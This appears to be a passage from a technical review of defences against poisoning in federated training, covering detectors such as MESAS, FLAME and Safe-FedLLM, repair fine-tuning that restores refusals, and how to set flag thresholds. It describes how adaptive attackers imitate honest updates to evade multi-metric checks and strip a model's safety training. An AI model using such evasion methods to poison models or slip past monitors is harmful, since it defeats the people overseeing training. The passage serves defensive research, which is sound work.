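Honest training may undo some of this harm. If it reverses 5 per cent of the accumulated total each round, the total levels off at about 1.05. If it reverses only 1 per cent, the total reaches 3.3 after 100 rounds and is still rising. The reversal rate is unknown for language models, but in the simulations by Tao and colleagues, rounds without a malicious client did not restore the model's safety.

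The second view contributes much less when honest clients hold different data, because the server then has to lower its cosine limit:

| Cosine limit | Most harm per update, with length at most 1.2 | Reduction from the length limit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 56% |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 1.16 | 3% |

The last row uses the limit from the earlier example, which flagged no honest clients when their similarities ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. At that limit, the direction check is almost useless against this kind of harm.

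Adding a third view may not reduce the harm an imitator can do. Suppose the server also rejects updates more than 0.6 from m in Euclidean distance. The most harmful update that passes the first two checks is 0.53 from m, so it also passes the third. The new limit does reject very short updates, but these may well come from honest clients. Tightening it to 0.4 would lower the greatest possible harm to 0.4, but would also exclude every honest client beyond that distance. A view that responds to h directly would work better. If the harm consists of lost refusals and a set of safety prompts reveals any h above 0.2, the limit per update falls to 0.2 without changing the other cut-offs.

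The possible harm also depends on the decision rule. If the server removes a client only when both length and direction are suspicious, it accepts the union of the two regions instead of their intersection. An update of any length then passes if its direction is close enough to m, so the harm is again unlimited.

### MESAS against attackers who match several metrics

Supporters of multi-view detection often make the stronger claim that views conflict. Making an update look normal in one view would make it look abnormal in another, so an attacker could not both do harm and stay hidden. *Defending the Edge* argues this for a combination of representation similarity, eigenvalue spectrum and direction, claiming that attackers can satisfy any one of these measurements but not all three at once.

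Krauß and Dmitrienko tested the claim with MESAS, their detector with six metrics. In most of their tests, 20 clients, nine of them malicious, trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. The attackers knew the server's code and could try to evade several metrics at once. The table shows the share of triggered images on which the backdoor succeeded.

| Malicious updates | Plain averaging | FoolsGold | FLAME | FLTrust | MESAS |
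|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added imitation | 42.94% | 1.85% | 79.17% | 23.08% | 1.85% |
| Last layer looks honest | 63.54% | 63.54% | 88.80% | 45.54% | 1.95% |
| Euclidean distance looks honest | 83.74% | 1.85% | 84.53% | 74.71% | 1.85% |
| Clients hold very different data | 77.37% | 76.03% | 79.17% | 81.61% | 2.37% |

In the first three rows, averaging only the honest updates gives 1.85 per cent, so MESAS removed practically all of the backdoor. FoolsGold did equally well until the last layer looked honest. In these tests it examined only that layer, so it had nothing left to detect. (The attackers in that row also used more poisoned data.)

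Krauß and Dmitrienko then tried to defeat MESAS itself. Their attackers matched honest clients on cosine distance, Euclidean distance, and the smallest and largest change, but still deviated in the variance of the parameters and in COUNT, the number of parameters that increased. In a few experiments the attackers also matched the variance, but the model's accuracy on ordinary images "suffered immensely". They never matched COUNT along with the other metrics. This is the most direct evidence that views can conflict, although the paper's main text gives no detection rates or accuracies for these attempts.

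The intersection may still contain harmful updates, although the attackers in this test could not reach one. Six metrics, measured on the whole model and on every layer, yield at most several hundred numbers per client, while the update has 11 million, so a great many different updates must share the same values. COUNT was the main obstacle because it changes in jumps, which ordinary training cannot follow. This is a difficulty for one way of searching, and Krauß and Dmitrienko say that better methods may appear.

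The tests are also narrower than the paper's summary suggests. The summary mentions nine backdoors, but three of these attacks only try to lower accuracy, and the table comparing all nine includes no adaptive attackers. MESAS kept the success rates of the six backdoors to 3.71 per cent or less and classified 95 to 100 per cent of clients correctly under the other three attacks. However, two of the backdoors succeeded on less than 7 per cent of images even without a defence.

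The experiments covered three image datasets, CIFAR-10, MNIST and a collection of traffic signs, but the adaptive tests focused on CIFAR-10. With a smaller classifier on CIFAR-10, backdoor success was 10.32 per cent without a defence and 10.80 per cent with MESAS, so detection did not help. In the first round of a federation with very different client data, backdoor success was 80.85 per cent when the server merged every update and 41.64 per cent with MESAS. Honest updates alone gave 37.97 per cent, because the model was still so unreliable. The paper reports no adaptive attackers for its only language experiment, which used film reviews.

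### Why small deviations get through

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, a paper they have since revised, argue that detection alone cannot be enough. They describe an attack by its deviation δ, the expected distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

δ = ‖E[average honest update] − E[average malicious update]‖₂

Because honest updates vary, a detector that permits learning must in practice accept a range of them, and a malicious update close enough to the honest average falls within that range. In the earlier example, any update within 0.2 of m passes both the length limit and the cosine limit, whichever direction it deviates in. More views can shrink this range, but the server cannot eliminate it without rejecting honest clients.

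The argument does not show how much damage a small deviation can do. The accepted zone would be harmless if removing a model's refusals took a large change, but it is dangerous if many small changes are enough. Multi-Model Rotation did worst against slow drift, which is an attack of this second kind. Distance also doesn't fully determine whether a deviation is detected, because a deviation concentrated in one parameter can be small overall and still stand out in MESAS's largest-change metric.

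Fenaux and colleagues propose using repair against attacks with small deviations. After merging, the server trains the shared model further on clean data, which moves it back towards honest behaviour. Repair works best on weak backdoors, because removing a strong one requires changes large enough to damage ordinary accuracy. Suppose detection removes every attack with a deviation above δ₁, and repair removes every attack with a deviation below δ₂. If δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁, no attack survives both. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that such a pair of defences exists and support this with experiments, but they do not prove it.

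The definition of δ covers a single round. Small deviations can add up over many rounds, so unless the server repairs the model often, it may have to correct a total deviation much larger than that of any single update.

#### Thirteen defences, seven of them tested

Fenaux and colleagues analysed 13 defences that rely on one approach or combine several without regard to the size of the deviation. They assumed that the attacker knows the server's rule, its settings and every honest update of the round, which is more than a real client would know. This follows the practice in cryptography of designing for the worst case. They ran seven of the defences on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and broke all seven with one to four malicious clients. They did not test the other six, which include AlignIns, but argue from their design that similar attacks would work.

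The next table shows the results when the server added repair. Fenaux and colleagues consider a defence to have failed at 50 per cent backdoor success, and they tested up to eight malicious clients. Median-of-means splits the updates into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. The robust version repeats this several times.

| Defence before repair | Malicious clients needed without repair | Malicious clients needed with repair | Backdoor success after repair | Accuracy after repair |
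|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.66% | 74.86% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.87% | 76.03% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.51% | 79.56% |
| Length limit | 1 | 4 | 67.86% | 83.50% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.73% | 79.11% |
| Robust median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 94.26% | 81.18% |

Multi-Metrics, the only detector here that combines several distance measurements into one score, withstood the attack longest without repair, which suggests that its three measurements made the attack harder. But with eight malicious clients, the backdoor succeeded on 99.30 per cent of triggered images. Repair alone failed against even one malicious client.

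FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics resisted attack when combined with repair. All three discard some clients entirely, whereas the rules that failed only limit each client's influence. The successful combinations also worked on MNIST and on a non-IID version of CIFAR-10, although two malicious clients were enough to defeat Multi-Metrics without repair in the non-IID case.

Some of these results show only partial protection. Multi-Metrics with repair left the backdoor working on 35 to 38 per cent of triggered images in all three settings. The same combination cut the success rate to between 3 and 4 per cent against four existing attacks that did not adapt to the defence, so most of the 35 per cent probably reflects a backdoor that survived.

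The repair method, clipped super-fine-tuning, uses 2,000 clean images and a learning rate that rises and falls during training. Clipping limits the size of each training step; without it, repair often destroyed the model. The images amount to 4 per cent of all training data, less than the average client holds, and using more helped little. But the images come from the same source as the clients' data. A server that coordinates hospitals or law firms may have no comparable collection, so FLTrust's problems with unrepresentative trusted data could arise here too. Repair also reduced accuracy in some cases. With eight malicious clients, it lowered FLAME's accuracy from 80.06 to 74.86 per cent.

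Fenaux and colleagues did not test MESAS because its code is not public, but they predict that it would fail in the same way as Multi-Metrics. Krauß and Dmitrienko's attackers failed to match COUNT, but unlike Fenaux and colleagues' attackers, they did not use the honest updates from the current round. Nobody has tested whether those updates would be enough to let an attacker match COUNT. All of these experiments used image classifiers, and Fenaux and colleagues leave text to future work.

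### Repairing a language model's safety training

Ye and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. After the last round, the server fine-tunes the merged LoRA matrices for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, and others pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

They compare three sources for these examples:

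- **Level 1** takes them from existing datasets.
- **Level 2** has a separate language model write them.
- **Level 3** has the damaged model itself write them, with a reminder to answer harmful requests safely.

The table shows results for Llama2-7B on two of the four data pairs, with three of the ten clients malicious. DnC is a merging rule that checks for outliers along the direction in which updates vary most.

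| Method | BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat: Rule | MD-Judge | MT-1 | MaliciousGen and WildChat: Rule | MD-Judge | MT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 82.88 | 66.15 | 4.19 | 79.04 | 43.27 | 4.75 |
| Plain averaging | 49.81 | 25.96 | 4.14 | 30.58 | 5.78 | 4.40 |
| DnC | 55.96 | 25.38 | 4.00 | 45.58 | 9.04 | 4.49 |
| Level 1 repair | 68.65 | 44.23 | 4.11 | 50.38 | 13.27 | 4.61 |
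| Level 2 repair | 77.31 | 84.23 | 4.23 | 77.12 | 72.50 | 4.13 |
| Level 3 repair | 62.69 | 72.88 | 3.73 | 58.08 | 62.12 | 4.33 |

Level 2 recovered most of the lost Rule score and raised MD-Judge well above its value without an attack, which was possible because the undamaged model was not especially safe. Helpfulness sometimes fell. On the second pair, MT-1 dropped from 4.40 to 4.13, compared with 4.75 without malicious clients. Level 1 improved safety much less on that pair, so the choice of repair examples matters a great deal.

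The paper's abstract slightly understates existing defences when it reports that they improved safety by at most 4 points, since DnC raised the Rule score by 15 points on the second pair. Even with DnC, however, MD-Judge classified more than 90 per cent of the answers as unsafe.

Level 2 repair also worked in larger federations. With 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, it raised the Rule score from 37.31 to 79.23, which equals the score without an attack.

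Adding detection or robust merging before the repair made little difference. Ye and colleagues combined Level 2 with six other merging rules on the first data pair. MD-Judge scores then ranged from 82.31 to 88.08, compared with 84.23 for plain averaging followed by repair. In the image experiments, by contrast, one attacker defeated repair alone. This is probably because Ye and colleagues' malicious clients only trained on harmful data, whereas those in *Hammer and Anvil* also tried to make the damage survive. How well Level 2 would work against that second kind of attacker remains an open question.

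Like a probe set, repair can miss a backdoor if its examples don't include the trigger. This repair also comes after the last round, so anyone who uses the shared model before then uses the damaged version.

### Views that fail together

Views lose much of their value when the same malicious updates evade all of them. Suppose each view alone misses 60 per cent of malicious updates. The middle column of the table assumes the misses are independent. The last column assumes one fifth of malicious updates evade every view for a common reason, while each view independently misses half of the rest.

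| Number of views | Missed by all, independent failures | Missed by all, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 20.1% |

The operator would hardly notice the difference with two views, but with ten, the common cause accounts for nearly all the missed updates. Adding more views of the same kind cannot bring the share of updates missed below 20 per cent.

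Ye and colleagues found failures of this kind in a language model. They tested four merging rules with ten clients and five datasets, and examined the weight each rule gave to each client. Krum compares Euclidean distances, FoolsGold compares directions, DnC uses the main direction of variation, and Residual reweights clients by how far their parameters depart from a fitted trend. All four gave weight to malicious clients, and Krum gave no weight to two honest clients. Ye and colleagues attribute all these failures to the similarity between what harmful and ordinary instructions teach a model, which weakens any comparison between clients.

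The common cause may not affect every measurement of the parameters. Tao and colleagues' probe compares updates with labelled attacks rather than with other clients, so it is likely to fail in different cases. Pairing it with a view that compares clients would reduce shared failures more than adding another distance measure would.

Measurements on honest clients cannot show which attacks two views will both miss. Length and refusal rate might be completely uncorrelated among honest clients, and so seem ideal to combine, yet a backdoor with an unknown trigger can leave both normal. The correlation matrix from the previous section has the same limit, though it does help the server judge unusual combinations of scores.

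An operator can reduce shared failures by choosing views with different requirements. One distance, a safety test and a history view should share fewer failures than ten distances, even though they produce fewer numbers.

### Secret and randomized views

An attacker cannot deliberately match a measurement it does not know about, so secrecy looks like a way to strengthen a detector with little extra effort. How much it helps depends on what the server keeps secret.

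Hiding the formula offers little lasting protection. The obvious views are well known, and an imitator that stays close to honest updates in general will look normal on many views it never considered. Fenaux and colleagues also doubt the value of a private test dataset on the server, because clients hold the same kind of data and can estimate how a model would score on it. They did not test this argument experimentally.

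*FL-WBC* (2021) describes a defence in which honest clients alter their own training, partly at random, to weaken an attack's lasting effect. The paper argues that attackers cannot adapt to this defence because they lack the honest clients' data and cannot predict which clients the server will select or what the random values will be. These limits probably prevent an attacker from calculating the exact response, but they do not rule out an attack that works on average over the random values. The paper's conclusion that "no effective attack can be adapted" is therefore stronger than its reasons support.

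Choosing views at random can weaken a detector. In the example with two limits, a server that checked either length or direction, each half the time, would let through an update that does unlimited harm in half of all rounds, so checking both every time is better. Random selection makes sense for a view that takes too much computation to run on every client, such as a long set of safety prompts. If the server tests each returned model with a probability of one fifth, a malicious client that would always fail the test has an 11 per cent chance of going untested in ten appearances. On average, the server accepts four of its updates before the first test.

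The server could instead create new measurements each round, for example by comparing clients along a secret random direction in parameter space, but this is usually too weak. In the earlier LoRA example, a malicious client deviates in only 1,000 parameters. Along a random direction, that deviation is typically 0.05σ, while honest clients vary by σ. The deviation is therefore almost never detectable, even though the attacker cannot predict the direction.

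Secret prompts are more promising when the harm is broad. An attacker that knows the safety prompts may be able to preserve the model's refusals on those prompts and remove its refusals elsewhere. But if the server draws fresh prompts from a wide range of harmful requests, an attacker that wants the model to comply with harmful requests in general cannot exempt the tested ones. Fresh prompts add little protection against a backdoor with a trigger the server doesn't know.

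A server can also change its defence in response to what it observes. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) treats this as a game in which the server moves first and does not know which type of attacker it faces. Before federated training begins, the server uses simulated attacks to learn a policy and a way to adapt it during the real federation. The paper proves that the learning method gets within ε of an equilibrium using on the order of ε⁻² training steps and ε⁻⁴ samples per step, so halving ε can take 64 times as many samples in total. The guarantee applies to the game as modelled, so its value against an imitator depends on whether the simulated attackers included one.

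## Setting thresholds and responding to flags

The server flags a client whose anomaly score crosses a threshold. The operator chooses that threshold and decides what the server does with flagged clients. Both choices most affect honest clients with unusual data, because their scores overlap with those of malicious clients.

### Which honest clients a detector flags

A client with text in a rare language sends an update in a direction that few others share, so its cosine similarity to the centre of the round is low. Its model may also have a high loss on probe texts in other languages. Specialist text, such as patents or pathology reports, can have the same effect. A client with only 30 short texts trains on them repeatedly, so its update reflects their quirks. Faulty hardware can stop training early, which makes the update very small, or corrupt the numbers, which can make it very large.

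Other views can help clear some of these clients. A client whose data is in a rare language should look consistent with its own past behavior, and its model should still refuse harmful requests. Neither check depends on how the other clients behave in that round.

Excluding clients that hold rare data can damage the shared model in ways that an average score hides. Suppose four of 200 clients supply all of a federation's Welsh text, and the server excludes them in 80 per cent of rounds. If every client's update has equal weight, their share of the merged updates falls from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. If the model's score in Welsh then drops by 20 points, and Welsh makes up 2 per cent of the test questions, the overall score drops by only 0.4 points.

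The excluded clients spend computing time on a model that works poorly for them, and they may lose payment or access if the operator treats a flag as proof of malice. Exclusion can also lead to repeated flags, because if the shared model learns little from a client's data, the client's next update has to make the same large correction, and the detector is likely to flag it again.

Faulty hardware is different because the model is better off without a corrupted update, but the client still needs a fault report instead of an accusation. *GShield* is meant to filter "malicious or low-quality" updates with a single test, so the operator can't tell from a flag which of the two caused it.

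### MESAS on clients whose data differ

Krauß and Dmitrienko tested MESAS on clients whose image data differed sharply. They gave each client a 50% chance of holding images from each of the ten classes and set the proportions at random. One client had 2,461 images of one class, 99 of another and none of the other eight.

The table compares MESAS with an average of only the honest updates, which is what a perfect detector would produce. All figures are percentages.

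| Setting | Accuracy, honest updates only | Accuracy, MESAS | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, honest updates only | Backdoor success, MESAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clients, round 50 | 32.45 | 37.52 | 77.37 | 12.71 | 2.37 |
| 20 drawn from 100, round 50 | 40.47 | 40.95 | 70.58 | 15.14 | 2.00 |
| 20 drawn from 100, round 50, enlarged malicious updates | 40.47 | 46.70 | 87.10 | 15.14 | 0.08 |
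| 20 clients, round 1, enlarged malicious updates | 36.09 | 47.29 | 85.41 | 37.97 | 15.58 |

MESAS removed most or nearly all of the backdoor in these tests, and at round 50 no other defence that Krauß and Dmitrienko tried came close. But if it had removed exactly the malicious clients, its results would match those for honest updates only. They differ in every row, so MESAS misjudged at least one client each time. Since the backdoor succeeded less often under MESAS than with honest updates only, the errors were probably removals of honest clients, which the results tables don't count.

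Removing those clients apparently raised accuracy, by five points in the first row. An operator tuning the detector only for accuracy might therefore prefer settings that exclude unusual clients. These tests each cover a single round, so they don't show what the model would lose if MESAS excluded the same clients for the rest of training.

### Why most flags can be false

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false flags when few clients are malicious. If a share π of clients is malicious, and the detector flags a share t of malicious clients and a share f of honest ones, its precision is:

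πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If one view is enough to flag a client, the vote over five independent views described earlier flags 9.6 per cent of honest clients and 83 per cent of imitators. In a round with 200 clients, ten of them malicious, the server then flags about 18 honest clients and eight malicious ones, so its precision is 31 per cent. If two views must agree, the rates fall to 0.4 and 47 per cent. The server then flags 0.7 honest clients and 4.7 malicious ones on average, and precision rises to 87 per cent.

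Precision changes with the number of attackers, although the detector stays the same:

| Malicious clients among 200 | Precision, one view enough | Precision, two views needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 8% | 55% |
| 10 | 31% | 87% |
| 60 | 79% | 98% |

Many experiments use federations in which 20 to 50 per cent of clients are malicious. Their reported precision will be too high an estimate for a federation with few or no attackers.

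The same effect appears in a language model. Tao and colleagues tested the client-level probe on Llama3.1-8B with one pair of datasets, and it caught every malicious update whether two or five of the ten clients were malicious. The false positive rate was about the same with two malicious clients (13.04 per cent) as with five (13.79 per cent), but precision was 70 per cent with two and 88.57 per cent with five. If the detection and false positive rates measured with two malicious clients also held in a federation where 5 per cent of clients were malicious, precision would be about 29 per cent.

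Higher precision also means missing more malicious clients. In the example with ten malicious clients, excluding everyone flagged by at least one view leaves about 1.7 malicious clients in the merge, or 1 per cent of those remaining. Requiring flags from two views leaves 5.3, or 2.7 per cent. The operator has to decide whether removing another 3.6 malicious clients is worth excluding another 17 or 18 honest ones.

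### Why false flags fall on the same clients

If one view is enough to flag a client, the false positive rate is 9.6 per cent, and an honest client has an 87 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in 20 independent rounds. Requiring two views lowers that chance to 7 per cent. Over the same 20 rounds, a rule that bans a client after three flags would ban 30 per cent of honest clients if one view is enough, and almost none if two are required.

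Real flags are not independent from round to round. A client with Welsh text this week will have Welsh text next week, so whatever made its update unusual is still there. The same average false positive rate can therefore hide very different treatment. Suppose the detector flags a tenth of honest clients in 80 per cent of rounds and the rest in 1.8 per cent. The average is still 9.6 per cent, but the consequences over 20 rounds are different:

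| | Flags spread evenly | Flags concentrated on a tenth of honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| Honest clients flagged at least once | 87% | 37% |
| Average flags for an ordinary client | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Average flags for an unusual client | 1.9 | 16 |

Concentration reduces the number of honest clients that the server ever flags, but it shuts a few of them out almost completely.

Repeated flags are also weaker evidence when false flags concentrate on the same honest clients. If flags were independent, an honest client would collect ten or more in 20 rounds only about five times in a million, and the operator could safely treat such a record as proof. But in the concentrated case, an unusual honest client averages 16 flags, and an imitator that the detector flags 83 per cent of the time averages 17. Counting flags can't tell these clients apart, so the operator needs different evidence, such as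 a safety test or information about the client's data.

### Fixed, per-round and history-based thresholds

#### Fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold is easy to explain and applies the same standard to every client throughout training. Tao and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8 for their probe. In their experiments, honest updates usually scored below 0.8 and malicious ones tended to score higher. This supports using 0.8 in that setting, but another model or dataset may need a different threshold.

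A fixed threshold becomes less accurate when the scores drift. Suppose it starts by flagging 2 per cent of honest clients and 30 per cent of imitators on one view, and all scores then move by 0.05 standard deviations per round. If the scores are normally distributed, the flag rates change as follows:

| Rounds since calibration | Scores rise: honest flagged | Scores rise: imitators flagged | Scores fall: honest flagged | Scores fall: imitators flagged |
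|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| 10 | 6% | 49% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 20 | 15% | 68% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 40 | 48% | 93% | Under 0.01% | 0.6% |

Rising scores are easier to notice than falling ones because the server suddenly flags many more clients. When scores fall, the server flags few or none, and the operator may conclude that the attack is over.

#### Per-round thresholds

A threshold calculated from the current round, such as three scaled deviations from the median, avoids this problem because it moves with the scores. It needs enough clients in the round, most of them honest. Because it is relative, it can also flag the most unusual honest clients when no client is malicious.

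Statistical tests can reduce that risk, since the server removes clients only if their scores are too lopsided to be due to chance, but the operator still has to choose a significance level. Krauß and Dmitrienko raise MESAS's level when clients' data differ more, presumably because honest variation would otherwise hide an attack. MESAS therefore removes clients on weaker evidence in the federations where honest clients differ most. An operator who follows these settings has to know how much the clients' data differ, and the server can't see the data. This limits the tests' use as what Krauß and Dmitrienko present them as, an alternative to hard thresholds that works with any data distribution.

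#### History-based thresholds

A server can also compare each client with what was normal in earlier rounds. *GShield* learns this from an initial phase of 5, 10 or 15 rounds in which it assumes that no client is malicious. In each of these rounds, the server compares the updates' last layers by cosine similarity, divides the clients into two clusters and keeps the larger, denser one. It records the mean and standard deviation of that cluster's similarity scores and averages them over the phase, giving μ and σ. Afterwards it accepts a client with similarity score x only if:

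|x − μ| / σ ≤ z

The constant z sets how strict the test is. μ and σ stay fixed for the rest of training, so drift can also affect *GShield*.

The way it learns the baseline puts unusual clients at a disadvantage. Every client is supposed to be honest during the initial phase, yet the server discards the smaller cluster as outliers or low-quality updates. The baseline therefore describes only the most typical honest clients. A client whose data is in a rare language may be left out and then fail the test in every later round.

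*GShield* was tested on network traffic records and images, against clients that relabelled one class as another. On one of the traffic datasets, with 25 per cent malicious clients and an initial phase of five rounds, the final model recognized 77 per cent of the attacked class. Under the four other defences tested, it recognized less than 1 per cent. With 15 initial rounds, *GShield*'s figure fell to 62 per cent on that dataset but rose from 84 to 91 per cent on the other traffic dataset. The main results were this recognition rate and a general accuracy score, neither of which measures how many honest clients the server excluded.

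### Thresholds for groups of clients

Separate thresholds can protect honest clients when their scores are known to differ between groups. Suppose 171 honest clients have ordinary text and 19 have text in a rare language, and the scores of the 19 are two standard deviations higher on average. A single threshold that flags 2 per cent of the larger group flags 48 per cent of the smaller one. Raising the smaller group's threshold by two standard deviations lowers its rate to 2 per cent.

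The higher threshold also makes attackers in the rare-language group harder to detect. The common threshold would flag an imitator in 30 per cent of rounds, but if the imitator joins the rare-language group, the higher threshold flags it in only 0.6 per cent. The operator should therefore assign groups using information it can verify, such as a contract with a hospital in a particular country, rather than what clients say about themselves. Grouping clients by their updates doesn't solve the problem, because malicious clients with similar updates could form their own group and look normal within it.

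Small groups also provide few scores per round. If each round draws a tenth of the clients, only about two of the 19 will take part, so the server has to pool scores over many rounds to set their threshold. Malicious clients can also make up a larger share of a small group. Ten malicious clients are 5 per cent of a federation of 200, but if all ten joined these 19 honest clients, they would be 34 per cent of the group. The experiments on MESAS, *GShield* and Safe-FedLLM did not test group thresholds, so it is unclear how much they would improve fairness or reduce detection in practice.

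### Recalibrating without following the attacker

Regular recalibration limits drift. In the earlier example, resetting the threshold every ten rounds would keep the honest flag rate at about 6 per cent or less when scores rise. An attacker could still exploit the gap between resets. If honest scores have fallen since the last reset, a malicious client can deviate further than usual without being flagged.

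Faster recalibration closes that gap, but it also lets the scores of undetected malicious clients shift the baseline sooner. Suppose these clients make up 10 per cent of accepted clients and always score 1.5 standard deviations above the current baseline. If honest scores don't change, the baseline settles 0.17 standard deviations too high, or one standard deviation too high if 40 per cent of accepted clients are malicious. The baseline may never settle if the harmful updates change the shared model and honest clients' scores move with it.

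A server can guard against this by keeping a second reference that doesn't depend on recent clients, such as a fixed set of safety prompts. If everything looks normal against the moving baseline but results on the fixed reference keep getting worse, the operator should investigate before recalibrating again.

Freezing the scores avoids recalibration, but it also preserves any mistakes. Tao and colleagues freeze their step-level and client-level scores after round 20 of 100, so an honest client that the probe has misjudged by then keeps its reduced weight for the remaining 80 rounds. In a larger federation, some clients won't have a score by round 20. If each round draws a tenth of the clients at random, 12 per cent of them will not have taken part by then.

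### Matching the response to the evidence

A server can vary its response to flags by setting several thresholds on the same score, with a mild response at the lowest. If merging a malicious update does nine times as much harm as excluding an honest one for a round, exclusion does less expected harm once the chance that the update is malicious exceeds 10 per cent. If the two errors are equally harmful, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. A permanent ban needs stronger evidence because it harms an honest client much more than one lost round.

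| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lower weight | The evidence is weak or this is a first flag | A malicious client keeps some influence |
| Exclusion for one round | The evidence against this update is strong | An honest client loses a round of work |
| Skipping the round | Nearly all clients in the round look malicious | Any honest work in the round is lost |
| Rollback | The server discovers the harm after merging | Honest progress since then is lost |
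| Human review | A client collects repeated flags or faces a ban | Review takes time, and the reviewer can't read the data |
| Readmission | Other evidence supports a flagged client | A malicious client may return |

#### Lower weights and skipped rounds in Safe-FedLLM

Tao and colleagues reduce a suspicious client's weight instead of removing it. Each client i has a security factor qᵢ between 0 and 1, and the server multiplies the client's number of training examples nᵢ by it:

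wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σᵢ [nᵢqᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼqⱼ] Δᵢ

If three clients have 500 examples each and factors of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1, their weights are 49, 46 and 5 per cent. Plain averaging would give each a third.

The three levels of the detector calculate the factor differently. At the client level, the factor for one round is 1 − g(s), where s is the probe's score and σ is the logistic function from the probe:

- g(s) = ½ σ(10(s − 0.4)) if s is at most 0.8
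- g(s) = ½ [1 + σ(10(s − 0.9))] if s is above 0.8

| Probe score | Factor for the round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 |
| Just above 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.13 |

The server averages these factors over the rounds in which the client took part. A client with the highest possible score in every round still has a factor of 0.13, which gives it about 6 per cent of the weight alongside two clients with scores near 0.

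The shadow level is much harsher. Its factor is (1 − ρ)⁷, where ρ is the share of local training steps that the probe classifies as malicious. The factor falls to 0.48 if one step in ten is classified as malicious, and to 0.08 if three in ten are. Frequent false flags would therefore hurt honest clients, but the shadow level flagged at most 0.57 per cent of honest updates on Llama. The step level flagged 5 to 18 per cent, depending on the data and the number of malicious clients.

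At the step level, a client can recover gradually from a mistake. Its factor is the share of its steps classified as honest, with older steps counting for 5 per cent less each time the client returns. Suppose all ten of a client's steps look malicious in its first round and all its steps look honest after that. Ignoring any starting values, its factor is 0.51 after one more appearance and 0.85 after five.

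Weights have to add up to one, so low factors have no effect when every client has the same low factor. Three clients with factors of 0.1 would each get a third of the weight, just as in plain averaging. Tao and colleagues therefore skip the round if the average factor is below 0.2:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ if (q₁ + … + q_K) / K < 0.2, for the K clients in the round

Under this rule, a round can proceed even when the probe classifies every client as malicious. If three malicious clients each have a steady probe score of 0.9, the probe classifies all three as malicious, but their factors average 0.25, so the server still gives each a third of the weight. With equal scores, the server would skip the round only if the scores were above about 0.94. Raising the skip threshold would prevent this, but the server would skip more rounds. Alternatively, the server could skip whenever the probe classifies every client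 as malicious.

Skipping should be rare in this federation. When three of the ten clients are malicious and each round draws three at random, fewer than 1 per cent of rounds contain only malicious clients. With five malicious clients, the share is 8 per cent. Tao and colleagues don't report results without the skipping rule, so its contribution to their safety scores is unknown. In other federations, attackers who can trigger a skip at will could stall training, so the operator should monitor how often rounds are skipped.

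It is also unclear how much false flags reduce helpfulness. On one pair of datasets with three malicious clients in ten, the step level flagged 11.75 per cent of honest updates and the model scored 3.02 on MT-1. With the client level, which flagged 2.5 per cent, the model scored 3.95. Without malicious clients or a defence, it scored 4.17. This suggests that reducing honest clients' weights made the model less helpful. But on another pair, the step level flagged 9.75 per cent of honest updates and the model still scored 3.98, so false flags can't fully explain the low score on the first pair.

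#### Correction and readmission in FedDLAD

Ding, Yang and Huang, in *FedDLAD* (2025), try to correct both kinds of error after a first judgement. Some malicious clients end up among those the server trusts, and some honest ones end up outside. The method has four steps:

1. The server measures the cosine distances between all returned models. It then calculates how poorly each client connects to its nearest neighbours, using a standard outlier score, and divides the clients into a trusted and an untrusted group.
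2. For each parameter, it finds the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃ of all clients' changes. A change outside the range from Q₁ − μ(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + μ(Q₃ − Q₁) has its sign reversed. The constant μ sets the width of the range.
3. It averages the trusted group's corrected updates into a reference. It then pardons up to n untrusted clients, choosing those with the highest cosine similarity to the reference, provided that the similarity is above zero.
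4. It merges the reference with the average of the pardoned updates. The reference counts once for each trusted client, and the pardoned average counts once for each pardoned client.

The second step flips the sign of suspicious parts of updates in both groups and keeps the rest. It removes no clients from the trusted group. Suppose five clients change a parameter by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 thousandths. The quartiles are 2 and 4, so with μ at 1.5 the normal range is −1 to 7, and the 20 becomes −20. The average of the five falls from 6 to −2, although the other four clients average 2.5. Setting the outlier to zero would have given an average of 2.

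This overcorrection may be why the method works. Ding and colleagues found that replacing outliers with zero or the median left the backdoor working on more than 40 per cent of triggered CIFAR-10 images, and these alternatives did worse on the three other datasets. Reversing the sign brought the average over all four to 2.4 per cent. The reversed values probably cancel parts of the backdoor that stay inside the normal range. But if the outlier comes from an honest client with a rare language, reversing it pushes the model away from what that client has learned, which is worse for the client than being left out.

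Ding and colleagues tested FedDLAD on image classifiers trained by 50 clients, a fifth of them malicious. Half of the clients took part in each round. The table shows what each stage added when clients had different data. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Stages used | FashionMNIST, backdoor success | FashionMNIST, accuracy | SVHN, backdoor success | SVHN, accuracy | CIFAR-10, backdoor success | CIFAR-10, accuracy |
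|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping only | 96.3% | 87.0% | 85.6% | 88.6% | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Grouping and sign reversal | 1.8% | 86.7% | 1.8% | 89.3% | 8.2% | 74.4% |
| All stages, including pardons | 3.5% | 87.7% | 0.5% | 90.4% | 4.7% | 76.2% |

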